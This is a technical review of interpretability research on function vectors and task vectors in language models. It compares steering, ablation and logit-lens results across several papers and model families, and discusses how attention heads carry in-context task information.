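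| Task in the examples | Task in the vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, without the vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the examples. The verb pair supports this best. None of their seven models produced "-ing" forms from a query without examples, so the vector must account for nearly all of the 0.95. The list pair is weaker evidence, because the models pick the first item in 30–96% of cases even without examples.

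The test also favors the vector, because overwriting the state deletes whatever the arrow had already gathered about the examples' task, so the two tasks never compete within one activation. The examples could influence the answer only if later attention heads attended to them again. The results suggest that they seldom do, so the model has apparently taken most of what it needs from the examples by the layer of insertion.

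### Why the layer matters

How well either kind of vector works depends heavily on the layer where it is inserted. Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and lose almost all their effect in later ones. The drop comes after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B, and at around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13B version. Todd and colleagues found both the strongest effects and the steepest drop in the largest models. The pattern is less clear for tasks where the answer is in the prompt. On GPT-J, accuracy on these tasks varied fairly little with the insertion layer.

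Todd and colleagues argue from this drop that the function vector triggers computation in the middle layers, and that these layers produce the answer. The vector is an average over prompts with many different queries, so it cannot contain the answer to a new one. If it only made a whole class of words more likely, it should work at least as well when added late, because the residual stream carries whatever a researcher adds through to the final layer. A country-capital vector of this kind would favour all capital cities, and the model's existing association between France and Paris would determine which one it outputs.

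Part of the drop could occur because states tend to grow longer in later layers, so a vector of fixed length changes them less. Late layers do respond to some additions, however. Todd and colleagues cite earlier work by Merullo and colleagues, who found word-vector offsets in language models that work best in late layers and have little effect in early ones. The late drop is therefore good evidence that a function vector needs further processing, though it does not identify which components do this.

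Task vectors also work best at middle layers, and Hendel and colleagues found the peak at a similar layer in every model they tested, even though the models differ in depth. Their curve needs a different explanation, because the vector itself changes with the layer. A state saved from an early layer may not yet contain the task, because the information from the examples has not all reached the arrow token. Inserting a state at a late layer leaves the model too few layers to recover the new query, so performance would drop even if the task vector needed no further processing. Adding a function vector leaves the query information in place, so its failure at late layers is better evidence that the vector needs further processing.

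### Thirty-six models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to repeat these results. They tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Falcon, and task vectors on 29 of those models. The models had from 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks covered antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages.

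For function vectors, they first used settings close to those of Todd and colleagues, with an unscaled vector built from a few heads. They then tried eight numbers of heads from 2 to 1,024 and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 at every layer, which makes 2,048 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B. For task vectors, they varied only the layer. They divided the best accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five examples, and counted the model-task pairs for which this ratio passed various thresholds.

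| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues report that many models showed no improvement and some got worse, but they give no figure for either, and the statement also covers DoLa, a steering method that does not use averaged vectors. Their table gives only an upper bound on the share of pairings that failed to improve. Function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of pairings even after the full search, compared with 31% for task vectors and 53% for function vectors with default settings. Some of these pairings still improved. For example, a model could go from 5% to 30% on a task where five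 examples give 80% and still miss the table's lowest threshold, which is half of the five-example accuracy.

The table's results are, if anything, too favourable to the methods. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues kept the best of all the settings on a test set of only 50 word pairs, which tends to select scores raised by chance. They describe their summary as optimistic. They also divided by accuracy with five examples, although the function vectors came from prompts with ten, which usually give slightly better results.

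Task vectors worked better in larger models, and all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to them. Function vectors did not reliably work better in larger models. Their results in the Gemma 2 family were mixed and were especially poor in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, while the OLMo 2 models did about as well as the older OLMo. GPT-J responded well to task vectors on all the tasks, as it had for Hendel and colleagues, but Qwen2 7B, a newer model of similar size, failed on many of them.

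Function vectors worked better on average in models trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, particularly where the original model had responded badly. Task vectors generally worked worse or no better in the further-trained models. Translation out of English was the only type of task on which function vectors did poorly in many models. Hendel and colleagues had seen the same weakness with task vectors in the small Pythia model.

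### The dispute over the assumptions

Da Silva and colleagues argue that the failures come from flawed assumptions, chiefly that a small set of attention heads carries the task. That assumption fits GPT-J very well. On the capitals task, a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads did nearly as well as any vector built from more. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512. Across models, translation out of English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. In GPT-J, the same few heads had large effects on every task, but in Llama-3.1-8B the important heads varied from task to task.

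Some models did not respond to the vector at any layer, contrary to a second assumption, that every model responds at some layer. Among the models that did respond, the best layer varied widely with both model and task. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but badly on average across layers, so a researcher who picks the wrong layer could easily conclude that the method fails.

These differences remain unexplained. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, types of attention and other design features, and found no pattern that predicted success. They suspect that the amount and quality of training data matter. GPT-J was trained on about 400 billion tokens, and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. But the models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause.

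The Mistral result undermines the claim about a small set of heads more than the claim that averaged activations carry the task. Summing the mean outputs of 512 heads, half the model's total, still made Mistral name capitals from a bare query. With that many heads, a function vector is much more like a layer average and is no longer much use for locating the task.

Defenders of the original work can also point to the thresholds. Todd and colleagues' zero-shot scores for GPT-J exceed 50% on only two of their six tasks, 75% on one and 90% on none. The comparison is rough because they fixed the layer in advance and filtered the queries. Still, part of the gap between the two papers comes from how much recovery counts as success, so less of it is due to what the vectors did. The argument is weaker for Llama 2 70B, which averaged 83.8%.

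Their stronger reply concerns head selection. Ranking heads by their average effect over many tasks works better for GPT-J, whose tasks share heads, than it would for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues choose heads for each task and also search for the best layer and strength in each model. A poor score in the 36-model test may therefore reflect a poor choice of heads, or adding everything at one layer, which lowered accuracy in Pham and colleagues' experiments. But the more a researcher must adapt the heads to each task, the weaker the evidence that a model has one fixed set of heads for recognising tasks in general.

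Choosing heads separately for each task does not always help, either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) did this and found that the resulting function vectors behaved much like task vectors over a range of simple tasks, but function vectors did not work in its experiments with zero-shot prompts on Google's Gemma 3 models.

The scoring rule may also have lowered the recovery rate a little. Da Silva and colleagues accepted only the expected word, but a steered model sometimes gives a valid alternative, as Pham and colleagues found with antonyms. The same rule applied to the five-example runs, so it lowers the recovery rate only if the model gives valid alternatives more often when steered than when shown real examples.

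### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have repeated the basic gain on newer models. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) found that adding a function vector improves zero-shot accuracy, as Todd and colleagues had reported. Fine-tuning the vector by gradient descent improved accuracy by roughly a further 20% in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A plain average is therefore often not the best vector to insert, and a weak result with an averaged vector does not show that the model cannot respond to insertion. The fine-tuned vector is less informative about what the model itself computes from examples, because training may have added something new.

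In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), function vectors also worked in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that take images as well as text. The tasks involved relations such as one object being above or to the left of another. Insertion worked best in the intermediate layers, as it does for text.

Function vectors also improved zero-shot emotion classification in Qwen3-8B, according to *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Without the vector, the model answered two of the paper's altered prompts with "yellow" and "The man". With it, the answers were "fear" and "anger". Some of the zero-shot gain may therefore come from making the model name any emotion, rather than from helping it choose the right one.

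*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the broadest of the 2026 tests, and its results look much better than those of Da Silva and colleagues. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the original and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Inserting a vector raised accuracy by an average of 0.25 to 0.41, depending on the model. Across the six models, accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 on past tense and from 0.85 to 1.00 on plurals. Average accuracy fell below the zero-shot level in no more than 1% of cases.

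The method differs from the original in several ways, most of which make success easier. Nadaf's "function vector" is actually a difference-in-means vector, built from 15 prompts with examples and 15 without. The prompts also name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the vector does not have to supply the rule on its own. An answer counts as correct if the expected word appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually up to five tokens. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and strengths. The lowest strength is half the vector's normal size, and inserting the vector that weakly at an unresponsive layer would leave accuracy about unchanged. The best setting can therefore hardly do worse than no vector, which makes the 1% figure less impressive than it sounds.

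Even under these conditions, models differed sharply on some tasks. Naming the category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", worked 90% of the time in the original Gemma model and 9% of the time in the original Llama. Capitalisation scored between 0.41 and 0.87 in the Llama and Gemma models but below 0.09 in both versions of Mistral. Within each model, the vectors tended to work better on tasks the model already did well without them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors redirect abilities a model already has rather than teach it new ones.

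Nadaf's results agree with those of Da Silva and colleagues that instruction training made added vectors more effective in all three families. The gains were 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. The two studies diverge most over Gemma 2, where function vectors gave uneven results and difference-in-means vectors produced plurals almost perfectly. The studies used different vectors, prompts and scoring, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference, but how responsive a family appears can depend on the procedure.

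## Experiments on attention heads: where the task information comes from

Inserting a function vector tests whether it is sufficient to make the model perform the task, but not whether the model needs the heads that make up the vector when it has real examples. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling those heads while leaving the examples in the prompt, and measure how far accuracy falls.

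Researchers usually disable a head by replacing its output. Replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) also removes the part of the output that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may depend on that constant part, so accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with the head's average over prompts from many tasks (mean ablation) keeps the constant part and removes what depends on the current prompt. Mean ablation is roughly the reverse of measuring an average indirect effect, where a head's average output for one task is inserted while the model processes a prompt with shuffled labels, to measure how much this restores the correct answer.

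Ablation can understate a head's role if other heads compensate when it is disabled. Disabling many heads at once also harms a model regardless of what those heads do, so the usual control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. After "Ada Lovelace was born in London. Ada", for example, it attends to "Lovelace".

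In the prompt "big: small, hot: cold, early:", the current token is a colon, so an induction head attends to "small" and "cold", the words after the earlier colons. Neither is the opposite of "early", so copying alone cannot solve the task. In a prompt of film reviews, the head would attend to "positive" and "negative", which would at least supply the possible answers.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that disabling even a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, close to the level of guessing. With these heads disabled, the models also did little better on language tasks with examples than without.

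Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, directly compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second 50, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first 50. To find function-vector heads, they used each head's average indirect effect on 26 of the tasks from Todd and colleagues.

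They then mean-ablated the top 1–20% of heads on each list (10 to about 205 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B) and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, using 100 ten-example prompts per task. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. The effects were similar only in the smallest model. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, and the reduction approached that from ablating function-vector heads as the number of ablated heads rose.

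Overlap between the lists of induction heads and function-vector heads could explain the harm from disabling induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each list and found none in common in seven models and an overlap of 5–15% in the other five. The lack of overlap is weak evidence of separation in the smallest models, where 2% is only one to three heads. The two scores are also clearly related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector effect.

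Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of induction heads and function-vector heads, each time sparing the heads in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

These models therefore need their function-vector heads when they have real examples. The comparison with induction heads is less fair than it looks, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on right answers and induction heads for where they attend in random text. This difference probably explains part of the function-vector heads' larger effect on accuracy, although testing on separate tasks makes the result more convincing.

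Much of the earlier evidence for the role of induction heads relied on a different measure. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied small models and defined in-context learning as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. A model can improve on this measure by reusing names and phrases from earlier in a document, without inferring any task. Yin and Steinhardt, who call it the token-loss difference, found that disabling induction heads affected it more than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

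Crosbie and Shutova measured performance on tasks, so the choice of measure cannot explain their result. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to heads that do both jobs. This is plausible but unproven, because Yin and Steinhardt tested neither of the models that Crosbie and Shutova used, and all 19 of their test tasks were in natural language, whereas Crosbie and Shutova reported the largest drops in performance on abstract patterns.

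The main finding has since held up in models that Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained themselves. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they repeated the ablations, with exclusions. Their main comparison used three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all trained on the same text in the same order. One was a standard transformer, one started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers, and one applied a shared block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with examples more than disabling induction heads did, while disabling induction heads had the larger harmful effect on the token-loss difference.

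Disabling larger shares of the induction heads, however, reduced task performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. How much a model relies on induction heads thus depends partly on how its layers were built, even when the training text is the same.

### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with examples started to rise at about the same time as the induction scores. With only eight checkpoints per model, these timings are approximate, but the order was the same in every model.

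Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They suggest that induction is a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a more effective one. This would explain why pure induction heads matter little to task accuracy by the end of training, but not why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

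They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and whether their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but disabling those heads still hurt accuracy badly. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

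### Heads that identify the task and heads that choose the answer

Disabling a head shows that the model depends on it, but not what the head does. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* scores heads separately for two roles, narrowing the range of answers and choosing among them. These roles match the abilities that Pan and colleagues named task recognition and task learning in 2023. They had separated the two abilities by altering the labels in the examples, but had not traced them to particular heads.

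Both scores compare a head's output with the label words' unembedding vectors, the directions that raise the scores of those words. Let a be the head's output at the last token and P the projection onto the space that these vectors span. Let u_y be the vector for the right label and u_y′ the vector for a wrong one. Then

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = mean over y′ of a · (u_y − u_y′) / ‖Pa‖

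Suppose two labels have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first label is correct. A head that writes (3, 3, 0) scores 4.2 for recognition but 0 for learning, because it raises both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 4) scores 1.4 for each. Computing the learning score involves dividing by the recognition score, so a head can rank high for learning even if it writes very little in the label directions. The two rankings therefore differ partly because of how the scores are defined, and the ablations are better evidence that the roles are separate.

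Those ablations covered seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt, and the main results are for Llama-3-8B. Normally, nearly all the model's answers were labels from the examples. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut that share to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of answers that were labels from the examples by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave one of the labels, but more often the wrong one.

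Scrambling the letters of the example texts in the prompts, so that "I like it" becomes "tkl iieI", leaves the labels readable but destroys any link between text and label. Disabling learning heads then made almost no difference, while disabling recognition heads remained very damaging. When arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1" replaced "negative" and "positive", disabling recognition heads mattered little, but disabling learning heads still lowered accuracy.

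The result for arbitrary labels suggests that these recognition heads handle particular label words rather than tasks in general. Yet they were more consistent than learning heads across the seven datasets, whose labels differ. The paper treats them as a shared basis for recognising label sets, but if so, it is unclear why the model could perform the task without them when the labels were digits.

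Induction heads overlapped strongly with recognition heads, and disabling either group had much the same effect. This fits with induction heads picking up the words that follow earlier colons. The result seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little, but they could both be right, because in all seven datasets the model chooses among labels that already appear in the prompt, and these ablations did not exclude heads that were also function-vector heads.

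The paper also summed the outputs of each kind of head and inserted the sums into zero-shot prompts. On the classification tasks, the vector from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, and the vector from learning heads helped less. The learning-head vector helped more when the model had to write a short positive or negative film review, which another language model then rated for sentiment and coherence. High zero-shot accuracy on a classification task may therefore mean only that the vector carries information about which labels are possible.

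Both scores count only what a head writes directly towards the label words, so a head that passes the task to later layers without promoting any label itself would score low on both. Such heads may matter, because function vectors lost most of their effect in late layers in the insertion experiments, which suggests that they work largely through further processing. The scores therefore don't show that function vectors consist mainly of recognition heads.

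### Heads that work against the right answer

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang identified "writers", heads that support the right label, and "cancellers", heads that oppose it. The experiments used pairs of digits from 0 to 7, with each pair labelled A or B. In one family of tasks, the label depended on a comparison, such as "A if the sum is above 7". In the other, it depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

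The table shows the effect of zeroing the outputs of the supporting heads, the opposing heads, or both on 500 new prompts. Each entry gives the change in the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one, with the change in accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

| Rules and model | Supporting heads disabled | Opposing heads disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, Pythia 410M | −0.25 (−5.2) | +0.29 (+6.8) | 0.00 (+3.0) |
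| Comparison, Pythia 1B | −0.56 (−16.0) | +0.16 (+2.4) | −0.43 (−12.0) |
| Comparison, Pythia 1.4B | −0.32 (−7.2) | +0.15 (+4.6) | −0.13 (−0.4) |
| Divisibility, Pythia 410M | −0.39 (−0.8) | +0.16 (+3.4) | −0.14 (+8.4) |
| Divisibility, Pythia 1B | −0.99 (−23.4) | +0.21 (+3.6) | −0.78 (−16.0) |
| Divisibility, Pythia 1.4B | −0.49 (−0.6) | +0.13 (+3.6) | −0.38 (−5.8) |

A change of +0.29 multiplies the odds of the right label by about 1.3. The joint effect is always close to the sum of the separate effects, so it can be zero even when both groups matter.

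The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. If the digit pairs and rules were drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on the comparison tasks and 71% on the divisibility tasks. The intact models scored between 54.6% and 60.8%, so an intervention could raise accuracy just by making the model favour the common label. This may have happened in the mean ablations, where replacing both groups with their average outputs raised accuracy in all six cases, by 1.6 to 12.8 points, even though the average log-odds of the right label fell every time.

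The opposing heads respond to the content of the examples. For 20 of the 27, most of the direct effect on the answer came from the examples and the query, although opposing heads attend less than supporting heads to the example labels and more to the punctuation between items. For the strongest opposing head in each case, Wang kept the attention weights fixed and shuffled which token's information each weight applied to. This removed 52–83% of the head's negative contribution.

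In Pythia 410M, the group of opposing heads found with the comparison rules helps on antonyms. Disabling the group lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56 but raised the correct answer's score on country-capital prompts.

Averaging over tasks can hide a head whose role changes in this way. A head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.10 on one task and lowers it by 0.10 on another has an average indirect effect of zero, so it ranks the same as a head that does nothing. Ranking by the size of the effect, regardless of direction, creates a different problem because it can select both supporting and opposing heads. In Wang's tests on comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects included only 1 of 27 supporting heads but 9 of 14 opposing ones. On divisibility rules, they included 16 of 27 supporting heads and 1 of 13 opposing ones.

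A function vector sums head outputs, so opposing contributions can cancel inside it too. How often this happens is unknown, because Wang did not select heads by average indirect effect. Cancellation should be more likely in vectors that include many heads. But accuracy on capitals in Mistral kept rising until the vector included half the model's heads, so any opposing heads did not outweigh the rest.

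### How the examples in one prompt combine

The heads at the end of a prompt collect their information from the examples. Wang and colleagues used their single-prompt function vectors to study how each example contributes. They built on the two stages that Bakalova and colleagues described, in which examples first pick up information from earlier examples and the last token then gathers the results. Most of the detailed results are for Gemma 2 2B, with checks on five other Gemma and Llama models.

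To isolate one example's contribution, they masked the model's attention so that the last token could draw only on that example and the query word. The sum of the function-vector heads' outputs in this masked run is the example's own vector, v_i. They then fitted

v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

where v is the vector from the unmasked prompt. The weights depend only on an example's position and are the same for a whole batch of prompts. With three or five examples, the fitted vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real one and a mean R² of at least 0.875. Inserted into zero-shot prompts, it recovered at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy, according to the summary in Wang and colleagues' conference slides. A smaller check with 20 examples gave cosines between 0.85 and 0.97.

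An attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum, but Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the result trivial, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt. Masking out the other examples could have changed the weights in complicated ways, and one set of weights might not have fit many prompts.

They also compared the fit with one that used example vectors from other prompts for the same task. The mismatched vectors reached cosines of about 0.80–0.85, so much of what each example contributes is shared across prompts for the task. The remaining gap reflects changes in both the examples and the query word, because each example vector draws on both.

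To see how the weight of each example depends on earlier ones, Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with an isolated version. In the isolated version, they blocked attention between examples, and between the examples and the query word, but still let the last token attend to everything. Some of their prompts mix clear and ambiguous examples. In a past-tense task, "make: made" shows the rule, but "let: let" could also mean "copy the word". The table gives the fitted weights for Gemma 2 2B with five examples. In the past-tense prompts, only examples 2 and 4 are clear.

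| Task | Version | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense | Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Later examples mostly count for more in the isolated version, whereas in the intact model the clear past-tense examples dominate and a final example like "let: let" contributes almost nothing. Attention also shifts toward the clear examples. In prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples in the isolated version, slightly more than the 30% of an even split, and 61% in the intact model.

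The shift could improve the vector because the heads attend to better examples, which depends on the query and key vectors, or because earlier examples improve the information that later ones carry, which depends on the value vectors. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from either the isolated or the intact version, and the values from either version, testing all four combinations. They scored each resulting vector by its best zero-shot accuracy over a range of layers and strengths.

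Suppose accuracy is 0.30 when the queries, keys and values all come from the isolated version, 0.50 when only the queries and keys are intact, 0.35 when only the values are intact, and 0.60 when all three are intact. Intact queries and keys add 0.20 when the values are isolated and 0.25 when the values are intact, for an average of 0.225. Intact values add 0.05 when the queries and keys are isolated and 0.10 when they are intact, for an average of 0.075. The two averages add up to the total gain of 0.30.

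Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and their order, queries and keys contributed at least 0.05 in 146 combinations, and values did in 56. Values reached that level without queries and keys in only 3. On ordinary tasks, neither reached it in 48 of 90 combinations, so interaction between examples often adds little when every example is clear. When this interaction does help, it mostly changes where the heads attend.

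The keys of clear examples attract attention even without information from other examples. In the isolated version, replacing the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed the preference for clear examples, and attention then depended mainly on position. The query vector at the last token also matters, and on most ambiguous tasks it depends more on the examples than on the query word. In one such test, the function vector's accuracy was 0.52 normally, 0.39 when the query vector came from a prompt with a different query word, and 0.19 when it came from a prompt with unrelated examples. The exception was capitalisation, where the query word mattered more.

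For averaged vectors, the additive result has a simple consequence. If each prompt's vector is a weighted sum of example vectors, then the average over prompts is approximately

v̄ ≈ w_1 v̄_1 + w_2 v̄_2 + … + w_n v̄_n

where v̄_i is the mean vector for examples in position i. An average over 100 prompts with ten examples each thus combines about 1,000 example vectors. The model weights the examples before the researcher takes the average, so the result favours clear examples over ambiguous ones, though a researcher who sees only the average cannot tell which examples shaped it.

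Because of the same arithmetic, an averaged vector that works is weaker evidence that the model uses a single rule. Each example can add its own evidence about the task, and the sum can point in a useful direction even if the function-vector heads never select one interpretation. Wang and colleagues leave open whether later layers select one. They tested only short word-to-word tasks, where one direction may be enough to specify the answer.

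## Reading the vectors: what their contents show

If an averaged vector held one clear description of a task, a researcher might recognise the task by inspecting the vector, without testing it on prompts. The simplest way to inspect a vector is the logit lens, which ranks words by how strongly the vector promotes them.

### Decoding a vector into words

Todd and colleagues applied the model's output step directly to their function vectors. The table lists the five highest-ranked tokens for each of the six main tasks.

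| Task | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| English to French | Fragments, including "masc" and "embr" |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |

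Four of the lists consist of possible answers to the task. They suggest a range of answers more than a rule, since a list of capitals would fit "name the capital of a neighbouring country" equally well. The antonym list contains words about opposition. The French list is unreadable, although its vector made GPT-J translate 44.7% of the test words.

Hendel and colleagues decoded whole hidden states from LLaMA 13B and found some words that describe the task. The top ten for "previous letter" included "alphabet" and "preceding", and the top ten for French to English included "English". None of these words appeared in the prompts. But the same lists contained "Cad", "Mason" and "Santi", so a reader who did not already know the task might not guess it.

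Comparing vectors with one another works better. Hendel and colleagues made 50 task vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, changing the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. A researcher could therefore match an unknown vector to a known task, though the match might depend as much on the kind of answer expected as on the task's rule.

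### Matching the words without matching the effect

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the favoured words explain what a function vector does. They decoded the vector v_t into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, kept only the k most probable tokens, and called the result Q_k. They then used numerical optimisation to find a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

v̂_k = the v that minimises CE(Q_k, D(v))

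Here D is the model's output step, and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. If only the top words mattered, the new vector should work as well as the original. The table shows accuracy on zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Fitted to top 100 tokens | Fitted to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
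| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

GPT-J averages 5.5% on these tasks without a vector, so fitting a vector to the top 100 words barely helps on four of the six. Capitals are the exception, probably because the model can pick the right city itself once the vector makes capital cities in general more likely. The score for capitals falls when the fit covers all tokens, but both scores vary so much between runs (standard deviations of 15 to 19 points) that the drop may be due to chance.

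The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 coordinates and its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an exact match over the whole vocabulary would determine nearly everything about the vector except its length, which the output step rescales. The remaining shortfall probably comes from small errors in the fit or from a wrong length, so it does not show that the vector contains something that word scores could never express. The experiment does show that two vectors can favour the same 100 words by the same amounts and have very different effects.

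### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf looked for a link between reading and steering on a larger scale, and expected to find tasks where the answer could be read with the lens but steering with the vector failed to produce it. The comparison reused the 12 tasks, difference-in-means vectors and six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models from Nadaf's steering tests. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =", and each template had its own vector at every layer. Nadaf could therefore also test whether vectors transferred between wordings.

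Steering accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the model gives the right answer with the vector added. For the lens, Nadaf took zero-shot prompts without the vector, applied the output step to the last token's state at each layer, and checked whether the first token of the right answer ranked in the top ten. A score above 0.10 counted as success on either measure. The 12 tasks and six models gave 72 cases.

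| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The result was the opposite of the prediction. Adding a vector at layer 4 of the original Llama model gave an accuracy of 0.880 on capitals, while the lens scored no higher than 0.056 at any layer. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the instruction-trained Llama scored 0.960 with steering and 0.047 with the lens.

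The vectors were also unreadable. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the 50 tokens that a vector favoured most were correct answers to the task, depending on the model. A past-tense vector that worked more than 90% of the time favoured "deo", "aber" and "aday". The vector for the first-letter task was a partial exception because it favoured single characters, though not the right ones.

Nadaf presents this as an extension of the earlier decoding results, but Todd and colleagues' past-tense vector did decode to past-tense verbs. The difference may come from how the newer vectors were built. Both sets of prompts name the task, so subtracting one mean from the other removes much of the information they share about the kind of answer required. The newer vectors also often come from early layers, where the lens works poorly.

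### What the comparison measures

Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation, and that steering works through directions the output step cannot decode. The ten cases in the table are weak evidence for the second claim, because the lens was applied to the model before steering. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output step, so a low score there means the model was not about to give the answer. The original Llama named the capital on only 8% of prompts without examples, so the lens would score low on those prompts whatever the vector contained.

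The count of ten against three also depends on the scoring. Each steering figure is the best result over all templates, layers and strengths. For capitals in the original Llama, the best template scores 0.880, while the eight templates average 0.665. Nadaf's stated rule uses the mean, but the table appears to use the best template. For example, naming a word's category counts as steerable in the original Llama although its mean is only 0.085, with one template reaching 0.40 and no other exceeding 0.14.

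Applying the stated rule to the paper's figures, with the lens scores unchanged, gives nine cases that are steerable but not readable and eight that are readable but not steerable. Three of those eight come from the task of reversing a phrase's sentiment, where the lens only has to indicate positive or negative, so random guessing would easily pass the 0.10 threshold. Without that task, the count is nine against five, a much smaller imbalance than ten against three.

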